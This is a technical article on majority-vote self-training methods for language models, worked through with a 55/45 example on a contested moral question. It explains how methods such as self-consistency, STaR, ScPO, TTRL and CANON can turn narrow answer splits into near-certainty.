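# Majority-vote self-training and the loss of uncertainty on contested value questions

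## What it means for a model to be uncertain about a value question

Majority-vote self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model without outside labels. The model answers each question many times, a program finds the most frequent answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The methods were developed largely for mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and the most frequent one is often right. But the procedure doesn't require a right answer, so it can also run on contested value questions, which are questions about what is right or preferable where informed people disagree and have no agreed way to check the answer.

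Suppose a model is asked in many separate runs, "Should you report a close friend who cheated on a professional exam?" It answers "report" 55% of the time and "do not report" 45% of the time. Majority-vote self-training would teach the model to answer "report", because that is its most frequent answer. Depending on the details of the training method, the 45% might stay about the same, shrink somewhat, or vanish. If it vanishes, the model takes one side of an open dispute every time anyone asks. Whether the outcome matters depends partly on what the 45% represented in the first place.

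### Where the two answers come from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The sampler divides every score by the temperature before the conversion, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of one over the temperature. If a model had to answer the exam question with a single token, and split 55/45 at temperature 1, it would split about 58/42 at temperature 0.6 and 88/12 at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the minority answer never appears, even though the model has not changed.

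Samplers usually also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on decoding methods, lists the recommended settings for reasoning with the open model family Qwen3 as temperature 0.6, k = 20 and p = 0.95. A 55/45 split therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampler.

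Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. This changes where the randomness sits. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of a final answer $a$ to a question $x$ as a sum over every reasoning trace $z$ that the model might produce on the way:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

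Here $\pi$ stands for the model's own probabilities, and the values of $m$ for all the possible answers make up the answer distribution. In the exam example, one trace might focus on the clients whom an unqualified professional could harm, and end in "report". Another might focus on what friends owe each other, and end in "do not report". By the end of either trace, the answer is nearly settled. So the 45% probably comes from variation between traces, and hardly at all from the choice of answer at the end of each one.

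Nobody can add up every possible trace, so researchers estimate the answer distribution by sampling. The fraction of sampled responses that end in a given answer is that answer's vote share, and the answer with the largest vote share is the plurality answer. It need not have a majority. If the model could also answer "talk to the friend first", the shares might come out at 40, 35 and 25, and "report" would win with well under half. (Someone has to decide which answers count as the same, too. That is easy when the answer is a number and much less so when it is a paragraph of advice, which is one reason experiments on moral questions tend to force a choice between fixed options.)

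Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies the standard formula to a model's answers over repeated runs:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\ln p(a)$$

A 55/45 split has an entropy of 0.688, almost the maximum for two answers ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$), so by this measure the model in the example is about as undecided as it could be. A 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.056, so a model that moves from 55/45 to 99/1 loses more than nine tenths of its entropy.

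The same change can be measured in odds. A 55/45 split is odds of 1.22 to 1, and a 99/1 split is odds of 99 to 1, which is 81 times higher. Training can produce an increase this large by applying a modest multiplier repeatedly. For example, tripling the odds at each step raises them 81-fold in four steps.

Many deployed models would not split their answers 55/45 to begin with. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put opinion-survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o under fixed personas, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were identical. When told to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, the model gave A in all 200 calls, although it could describe that distribution correctly when asked. In OLMo-2, an open model family, the gap between the requested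 and actual distributions grew at every stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It rose from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Moral verdicts can be just as fixed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 were nearly deterministic over repeated runs, and DeepSeek V3 less so. The 55/45 model is best read as a simplified example that isolates the effect of one kind of training, because in a real assistant, earlier training may already have removed much of the spread.

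### Three things called confidence

Three different measurements are called confidence: the vote share, the probability the model puts on the answer token as it writes it, and the certainty the model states in words when asked how sure it is. In the exam example, the vote share of "report" is 55%. In a single run that has just argued for reporting, the token probability of "report" could easily be 99%, and the same model might write that it is "about 80% sure". These last two figures are invented, but researchers find similar gaps when they measure more than one of the three.

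The clearest evidence that token probability and vote share can diverge comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) scored each measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On a visual mathematics benchmark, they compared a model that answers directly with a version trained to reason first. The score for a measure built on token probabilities fell from 0.41 to −0.06, while the score for vote share rose from 0.35 to 0.77. They attribute the fall to the reasoning, which commits the model to a conclusion before it writes the answer and so makes the answer token easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is correct. They tested this on another benchmark by blanking out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and scoring the same answer again.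 The ranking score for the answer's token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. These questions had right answers, but the mechanism requires only that the reasoning lead to a conclusion, as moral reasoning also does.

Token probability also depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt before them. The average token score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

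A model's stated certainty can also mislead. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that it was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same items, with the worst failures where the model's token probabilities were most dispersed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes items on which stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while signals read from inside the model do noticeably better. Asking a model how often it would behave in a certain way doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-reports with measured rates for twelve models on nine behavioural evaluations and found an average correlation of 0.04. Asking about AI agents in general predicted the model's own behaviour somewhat better (0.16). Finding out whether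 a model splits 55/45 on the exam question therefore requires sampling its answers.

From here on, "uncertainty" refers to vote share, the measurement that majority-vote self-training acts on. Vote share has limits even where answers can be checked. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples on hard science and mathematics questions and found only a weak positive link between vote share and correctness. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options in the list.

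Nobody can run this test on the exam question, because it has no agreed right answer. A 55/45 split there can't be called well or badly calibrated, and shows only how often the model gives each answer. The split may reflect considerations that are close to balanced, or it may partly result from an accident such as which option came first in the prompt, and we can't tell which from the number alone. That uncertainty is a reason to be equally cautious about assuming that the 45% is worth preserving and that the 55% marks the right answer.

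### Self-consistency

Majority voting began as a way to choose a model's answer, with no training involved. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling several reasoned responses to a question and returning the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its response, normalised for length, made almost no difference (74.1%).

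They reasoned that a hard problem has many routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. One of their examples asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40. Two sampled responses set the sum up differently and both got the correct answer, 25. The argument assumes that there is one correct answer for sound reasoning to reach. On the exam question, two careful lines of reasoning can reach different answers without either containing a mistake.

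When the split is close, a small sample can also put the less likely answer ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples to save computation, since these give most of the gain. For a model that favors "report" over "do not report" by 55 to 45, five samples put "do not report" ahead 41% of the time. Even with 40 samples, it comes out ahead in about a fifth of attempts and ties in roughly another tenth. The most frequent answer to a contested question can therefore change from one attempt to the next.

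Self-consistency hides the 45% from the reader but doesn't change the model, so a single response sampled afterwards will still be "do not report" 45% of the time. In their closing discussion, however, Wang and colleagues suggested using the method to "generate better supervised data to fine-tune the model", so that one run would give the accuracy of many. Training on the voted answers would change the distribution from which the votes were sampled.

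### How a vote can change the model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target text. If the target is "report" and the model gives it 55%, the loss on the answer is $-\ln 0.55 \approx 0.60$. The loss reaches zero only when the probability reaches 100%. The target doesn't show that the question was a close call, so a voted answer to the exam question has the same form as the answer to an arithmetic problem.

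Reinforcement learning works from scores. The model samples responses, a rule gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that earned more. In the majority-vote version a response earns 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer among the samples, and 0 otherwise. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from before this training. The objective, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write it in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, is

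$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for response $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The exam question shows how much the result depends on the penalty's weight, $\beta$. At 55/45 the model earns an average reward of 0.55 and incurs no penalty. Suppose it moves to 99/1 without changing the mix of reasoning behind each answer. The reward rises to 0.99 and the divergence is 0.54. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is about 0.94, well above the original 0.55. With $\beta = 1$ it is about 0.45, which is worse than not moving, though a smaller move toward "report" would still be an improvement. He et al. use the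 term "sharpening" for the general effect, in which probability shifts toward answers the model already favoured.

### Pseudo-labels before language models

Training a model on its own best guesses is much older than chatbots. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) used the unlabelled examples by favouring classifiers whose predictions on them had low entropy. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) took the class to which the network gave the highest probability and trained on it as though it were the true label. Lee noted that this amounts to much the same thing as penalising entropy. Raising the probability of the top class lowers the probability of the rest. He et al. trace today's confidence-based rewards for language models back to these two papers.

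Both methods assume that classes form clusters with sparse regions between them, so a sensible boundary runs through the gap. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, because few real animals fall halfway between the two, and a 55/45 prediction usually means that the classifier has not yet learned enough. A moral question can fall near the middle because the considerations on each side are closely balanced, and in that case low entropy doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

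Older self-training methods had some protection against close calls. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the usual algorithm as one that pseudo-labels only examples where the classifier's margin exceeds a threshold, then retrains on the enlarged set and repeats. A demanding threshold would exclude a 55/45 case, but a plain majority vote has no threshold and would label it.

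*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses "confirmation bias" to mean a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. A wrong guess becomes a training target, training on it raises the network's confidence in the guess, and the network becomes harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images. Training on blends of image pairs and their labels, which keeps predictions less extreme, reduced the error rate to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, blending still left an error rate of 32.1%. The remedy was to include a minimum number of images with true labels in every training batch, so that outside information continued to counter the network's own guesses.

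The exam question has no true labels to add to the batch. Strictly speaking, confirmation bias in this sense cannot occur there, because no pseudo-label is incorrect by any agreed standard. The feedback loop still operates, but it will not show up as a rising error rate.

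## How sampled answers become training data

Methods that train a model on its own answers run in a loop: the model answers a batch of questions, a filter selects some of the responses, training makes those responses more likely, and the updated model answers again. Researchers call repeated rounds of this expert iteration. Methods differ in their filter and loss, which determine what happens to a 55/45 split. Developers tested the methods below on mathematics, logic, science and commonsense questions. We can infer what each method would do to the exam question from its published rules, assuming that "report" and "do not report" are the only two answers.

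### A reference answer instead of a vote

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, requires reference answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using a set of questions with reference answers and a few worked examples. In each round, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question. STaR keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the reference. If it doesn't match, the model gets the reference answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. That reasoning joins the training set with the hint removed, so it looks as if the model found the answer unaided. The original GPT-J is then trained on everything collected in that round, and the resulting model answers the questions in the next round.

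STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to give the reference answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the self-consistency experiments, STaR reached 10.7% and direct training reached 5.8%.

To use STaR on the exam question, someone would have to supply a verdict, such as "report". If the model's response ends in "report", the filter keeps it. If it ends in "do not report", the model is given the verdict as a hint and writes an argument for reporting. Either way, the training set gains an argument for reporting and none against. If the verdict were "do not report", the same steps would produce an argument against reporting, even though the model favored it. The 55/45 split affects only how likely the model is to need the hint.

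One CommonsenseQA question asks where a man might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the options include both an airport and a train station. Zelikman and colleagues call the question fundamentally ambiguous, but the filter accepts only the reference answer, the train station, so the model can learn only from arguments for that answer.

They also warn that the filter works badly when guessing often succeeds. A random guess is right 20% of the time on a five-option question and 50% of the time on a two-option one, so binary questions let many poor rationales through. They call filtering these out "an open problem". Sampling at a higher temperature made the problem worse, because more responses reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Some correct answers on CommonsenseQA came with reasoning that only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question.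 The exam question is binary, so the filter would accept a bad argument for reporting as readily as a good one.

### Keeping every response that agrees with the vote

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might replace the reference answers, which would let STaR run on questions alone. Later the same year, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained Google's PaLM-540B on voted answers in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They sampled 32 responses to each question at temperature 0.7, found the most frequent answer, and kept every response that reached it. They then wrote each kept response in four formats, two with the reasoning and two with only the answer, so a question could supply up to 128 training examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these examples in the ordinary way.

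Training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5% when it gave a single response, and from 74.4% to 82.1% when its answer was chosen by a vote over many responses. A single response after training was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Fine-tuning a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model on the large model's voted answers also raised its score, from 29.7% to 57.4%.

Huang and colleagues call the kept responses "high-confidence", but they state no minimum vote share for the questions in their training sets. They filter for high confidence only when the model wrote the questions itself. They expect little harm because wrong answers usually win with fewer votes and so contribute fewer examples.

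This weighting does little to preserve the uncertainty in a close vote. If the exam question splits 18 to 14, the method keeps the 18 responses that say "report" and discards the other 14. The 18 become 72 training examples that all say "report", 56% as many as a unanimous question would supply. The loss does not directly penalise "do not report", but the probability of that answer falls as the probability of "report" rises.

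The model's less likely answer can also win a close vote. With 32 samples, "do not report" wins 23% of the time, and the method would then train the same model towards that answer.

### Preferring the most frequent answer to the least frequent

Self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO) takes the size of the lead into account. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, applied it to Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. For the mathematics questions, each round works as follows:

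1. The model writes eight responses to each question, and a program counts the final answers.
2. The program drops the question if the most frequent answer has less than half the votes.
3. It picks a random response with the most frequent answer as the preferred one, and a response with the least frequent answer as the rejected one.
4. Training uses the pair, with a weight that depends on the gap in votes.
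5. The trained model starts the next round, with a higher threshold in step 2.

When all eight responses agree, the program samples eight more at a higher temperature, in search of a different answer to reject.

The weight and the loss are

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{M_t(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{M_t(y^-\mid x)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right]$$

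$y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $V$ the number of votes for a response's answer, and $k$ the number of samples. $M_\theta$ is the model in training, and $M_t$ is the model at the start of the round, which serves as the reference model. $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed settings. The first term in the brackets favours raising the probability of $y^+$ relative to that of $y^-$. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on $y^+$, averaged over its length, and the weight $w$ multiplies both terms.

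Suppose the eight responses to the exam question split 5–3 for "report". Five votes meet the threshold of four, and the weight is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25, a third of the weight for a 7–1 split. A 4–4 split also meets the threshold, but its weight is zero, so the question has no effect on the model.

In the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold because training had made the models more consistent. They required 70% of the eight votes for GSM8K and 60% for MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A 5–3 split would therefore be excluded for GSM8K but kept for MATH.

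A 55/45 model won't always produce a close vote, though. In eight samples, "report" leads 48% of the time, "do not report" leads 26% of the time, and the rest are ties. If weights towards "do not report" count as negative, the average weight is about 0.10, which matches the model's ten-point lead for "report". So in the first round, the training push is proportionate to that lead on average, even though the weight from any single set of eight samples can be far from it.

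The higher threshold removes most draws from a near-tie, but the remaining draws exaggerate the lead. If the model were still at 55/45 in the second round, 31% of draws would reach six votes for one side or the other. Each would carry a weight of at least 0.5, and more than a quarter would favour "do not report".

ScPO rejects the least frequent answer, which is often a one-off mistake when the model samples eight answers to a mathematics problem. The exam question has only two possible answers, so the loss trains the model directly against the 45% answer.

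On GSM8K, the accuracy of a single greedy response rose from 41.2% to 61.0% after one round and 63.9% after two. Training on pairs chosen with the correct answers reached 64.3%, and Huang and colleagues' method, run on the same model, reached 56.7%. When Prasad and colleagues gave every pair the same weight, accuracy was 2.5 points lower in the first round and 1.3 points lower in the second. On MATH, they compared first-round thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The 50% threshold did best, since lower thresholds let in worse pairs and 70% left fewer than 700 pairs to train on. They could compare thresholds this way because the problems had known answers, so the same method can't be used to choose a threshold for value questions, which have no accuracy score.

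### A reward for matching the vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question and takes the most frequent answer as the label. It then trains the model on 32 of those responses, giving each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The updated model produces the next set of votes, so a question's label can change during training.

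On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Because the votes improve along with the model, the model can become more accurate than its original vote. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single responses ended up more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its initial vote.

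TTRL often works even when the vote is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the voted label was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that wrong answers are scattered, so when the label is wrong, most other wrong answers still don't match it and correctly receive 0. If a question has only two options, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, because wrong answers match the label and earn 1 while right answers earn 0.

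TTRL has no minimum vote share, so the exam question would count in full. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. At 55/45, each "report" response scores +0.90 and each "do not report" response scores −1.11. Added up over the group, the absolute values of these scores are close to the largest total any split can produce. TTRL would train even on an exact tie, because its published pseudo-code returns whichever of the tied answers came up first. ScPO's weight, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the vote approaches a tie.

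With 64 samples, "do not report" would still win about 18% of the votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of error, where a sample misses the model's true favourite, from cases where the true favourite is itself wrong. Only the first kind has a meaning for the exam question. For two answers, they bound its probability by

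$$\exp\left(-2m\left|\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of samples and $\rho$ is the probability of one of the answers. At 55/45 the bound falls below 5% only at about 600 samples. The actual probability falls faster and gets there at about 270, which is still four times as many as TTRL uses.

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy, PC-Dr.DPO, which trains on pairs as ScPO does. When the vote is unreliable, the method puts more weight on pairs where the current model already favours the winner, which makes the update more cautious. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it still turns a close vote into a winner and a loser.

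### Stricter and richer votes

Another way to handle unreliable votes is to withhold the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRL, which rewards the most frequent answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. A 55/45 vote fails the second test. SCRL can also mark an answer as negative, but only if its share is below 12.5% and the model was unusually uncertain while writing the responses that reached it, so the 45% answer would not be marked negative.

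This rule can still let the exam question into the training data, for two reasons. The first is sampling error. In 64 samples from a model that answers "report" 55% of the time and "do not report" 45%, "report" leads by enough to pass the test in about 37% of cases, and "do not report" does in about 3%.

The other gap is a small penalty that Yan and colleagues apply to answers the model wrote with above-average token uncertainty. If neither answer gets a label, this penalty is the only difference between their rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels out the penalty's small size. By the published formulas, training on the exam question could still push the model at full strength towards whichever answer it wrote with less token uncertainty.

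SCRL's strict rule helped most on hard problems. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% on AIME 2025 under SCRL and 2.6% under TTRL. On the easier AMC set, removing the strict rule made almost no difference (41.8% without it, 41.5% with it). On a set of physics problems, SCRL did worse than TTRL with the same model. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the answers being so scattered that SCRL too often gave no positive label.

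*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote count with a network of responses. It links responses that give the same answer, and the links are stronger when their reasoning shares more words and phrases and when the model assigned the text a higher probability. The label is the answer with the best combination of number of responses and strength of links, so a minority answer can win. In an 18–14 split on the exam question, the 14 responses would win if the links among them were about 1.3 times as strong as those among the 18. An answer could therefore win because the arguments for it are worded more alike.

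Mehrish and Vascon also scale each question's loss by how well the winning responses support each other. They apply this factor to the loss because GRPO would cancel it in the reward. But the factor measures agreement within the winning group, not the size of its lead, so a question with a near-tie between two coherent sets of arguments could still get close to full weight. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, and TTRL improved it by 20.4.

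*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents SCOPE, which weights answers by the model's confidence at each step of the reasoning, divides the responses into subgroups, and finds a separate consensus in each. In principle, the consensus could be "report" in one subgroup and "do not report" in another, so that both answers remain as targets. But SCOPE is meant to encourage broader exploration, which does not require the targets to match the model's original 55/45 split.

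### Consensus as context for a teacher

CANON uses the vote to choose a reference solution for the model. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, sample 32 responses and find the most frequent answer. From the responses that reached it, they select the one to which the model gave the highest average token probability. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this response as a reference solution and computes next-token probabilities at every position in all 32 responses. The model in training, the student, receives only the question and learns to match those probabilities.

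They compared several label-free methods on the same 83 AMC problems, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The untrained model scored 66.0%. Huang and colleagues' method reached 66.5%, ScPO 66.4%, TTRL 70.3%, SCRL 71.0% and CANON 76.5%. This is a weak test of ScPO, because only 12 pairs survived its filter. CANON reached 69.5% when the teacher read the consensus answer without the reasoning, so most of its gain came from the reasoning.

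For the exam question, the teacher would therefore be given a whole argument for reporting and then score all the responses, including those that end in "do not report". CANON does not reward or penalize either answer. The student learns to write as the model would after reading an argument for one side. If that argument strongly influences the model, the split could change a lot. If it has little influence, most of the 45% could remain. The loss does not include the vote share or the size of the lead.

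When Gkountouras and colleagues added a minimum vote share of one half, accuracy on AMC fell from 76.5% to 72.1%. Over a larger pool of questions, accuracy rose by 16.0 points where the initial vote share was between 0.4 and 0.6, but by only 1.0 point where it was above 0.8. So developers have a good reason to keep close votes in the training data for questions with known answers. If they use the same settings for value questions, close votes on those questions will stay in too.

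### What each method does with a near-tie

The table applies each method's rules to the exam question. "Minority answer" means the answer that loses the vote, which is usually "do not report".

| Method | Does training use a near-tie? | How strong is the push? | Does it push the minority answer down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Yes, if someone supplies a reference answer | Vote share has no effect on it | Only if the reference answer is the other one |
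| Voted fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues | Yes, with no minimum vote share | 56% as many examples as a unanimous question, for an 18–14 split | Indirectly, by raising the other answer |
| ScPO, Prasad and colleagues | 5–3: yes at first, but not under the later 70% threshold. 4–4: no | Weight of 0.25 for 5–3 and 0 for 4–4 | Yes, as the rejected response |
| TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | Yes, even an exact tie | Close to the maximum | Yes, through a below-average reward |
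| PC-Dr.DPO, Wang and colleagues | Yes | More cautious than for a clear vote | Yes, as the rejected response |
| SCRL, Yan and colleagues | No label at exactly 55/45, but about 40% of 64-sample draws produce one | Potentially full strength even without a label, through the uncertainty penalty | Not as a negative label, but possibly through the label or the penalty |
| CoRE, Mehrish and Vascon | Yes, and the minority answer can become the label | Depends on how well the winning responses support each other | Yes, unless it becomes the label |
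| CANON, Gkountouras and colleagues | Yes, with no minimum vote share | Depends on how much the consensus response sways the teacher | Indirectly, if the teacher shifts towards the other answer |

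## When a narrow lead grows into near-certainty

Training a model on its own answers does not by itself make it more certain. If the model answers each question once and is trained on every answer once, a 55/45 split stays at 55/45 on average. Voting shifts that average, and so do some common sampling and training choices, even without a vote.

### The neutral case

Suppose the model answers the exam question once and training makes that answer slightly more likely. An answer of "report" moves the model one way, and "do not report" moves it the other way. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show that the two movements cancel on average. Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$. Training on $y$ moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$, and the average of that gradient over everything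 the model might say is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

In the exam question, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) start at 0.20 for a 55/45 split. A small training step on "report" raises the log-odds in proportion to 0.45, and a step on "do not report" lowers them in proportion to 0.55. The first happens 55% of the time and the second 45% of the time. The larger steps on "do not report" offset their lower frequency, so the expected change is 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.

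"On average" leaves room for a lot of movement, though. As Sumit and colleagues point out, the argument rules out a systematic drift, and finite samples still add noise. Consider an extreme case, a model that draws 32 answers in each round and then adopts exactly the shares it happened to draw. No round favours either side, but the split wanders, and if one answer ever drops to zero it can't come back, because it never appears in the samples again. This takes about 44 rounds on average. In the end, 55% of such models always answer "report" and 45% always answer "do not report". The average over models is still 55/45, but no single model is uncertain any more. (Population geneticists know the same process as genetic drift.)

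Ordinary training moves the model only part of the way towards its samples in each round, so its answer probabilities wander much more slowly. In the one run where Sumit and colleagues came close to the ideal conditions, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat for five rounds.

### What breaks neutrality

With majority voting, the model answers several times and trains only on the winning answer. If $W$ is the probability that "report" wins, the expected push on the log-odds is $0.45W - 0.55(1-W) = W - 0.55$. The push is therefore the amount by which the vote exaggerates the model's lead. With one sample, $W$ is 0.55 and the push is zero. With three samples $W$ is 0.575, with nine it is 0.621, and as the number of samples grows it approaches 1. An exactly even split has no expected push, but it is unstable because the vote exaggerates any lead on either side.

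Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive the corresponding equation for GRPO, the algorithm that TTRL normally uses. For three samples per question, their formula reduces to an expected push on the log-odds of

$$\sqrt{2}\;p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

times the learning rate, where $p$ is the current probability of "report". This comes to 0.035 at 55%, 0.136 at 80% and 0.060 at 95%. So a narrow lead grows slowly, then faster as it widens, and slows down again once most groups are unanimous, since a unanimous group gives GRPO nothing to compare.

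Sampling settings can sharpen a model without a vote. Suppose the exam question has a one-token answer, the model samples it at temperature 0.6, training fits the model to those samples, and the next round does the same. Each round divides the log-odds by 0.6, so the share of "report" goes to 58%, 64%, 72%, 82%, 93% and 99% in six rounds. (With written-out reasoning, temperature acts on every token of the argument, and its effect on the final split is harder to predict.)

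Top-p sampling at a setting of 0.95 leaves a one-token 55/45 split unchanged, because neither answer reaches 95% alone, but it removes the minority answer from a 96/4 split. It also removes the alternatives at every reasoning step where one token has at least 95% of the probability. Sumit and colleagues found that this applied to 73% of steps at the start of their main experiment and 90% after five rounds, since more steps pass the threshold as the model sharpens.

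Fitting the same sample more than once can also make a model more certain. On the first pass, the sampled answer stands in for the model's whole distribution. Later passes pull the model further towards that answer without a fresh draw that might have gone the other way. At the extreme, a model that fits a single sampled answer until the loss is close to zero has a 55% chance of becoming certain of "report" and a 45% chance of becoming certain of "do not report". Like drift, repetition can remove the uncertainty from each individual model without favouring the leading answer. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening in their standard setup to repetition.

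### How a vote multiplies the odds

Reinforcement learning with a penalty makes it possible to say exactly where a vote leads. Take the objective from He and colleagues, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model, and suppose that "report" has won the vote. Let $q$ be the probability of "report" under the reference model and $p$ the probability under the new one. The reward doesn't distinguish between two arguments for the same answer, so the best policy keeps their relative probabilities as they were. The objective is then

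$$p - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The vote adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of the winning answer, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor doesn't depend on the margin of victory, so it is the same for a 5–4 vote as for a 9–0 vote.

For the exam question, the reference odds are 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22. With $\beta = 1$ they rise to 3.32, a probability of 0.77. The table also gives results for two smaller values of $\beta$, assuming that "report" wins every vote and training reaches the optimum each time.

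| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Fixed reference, any number of rounds | Reference reset, 2 rounds | Reference reset, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
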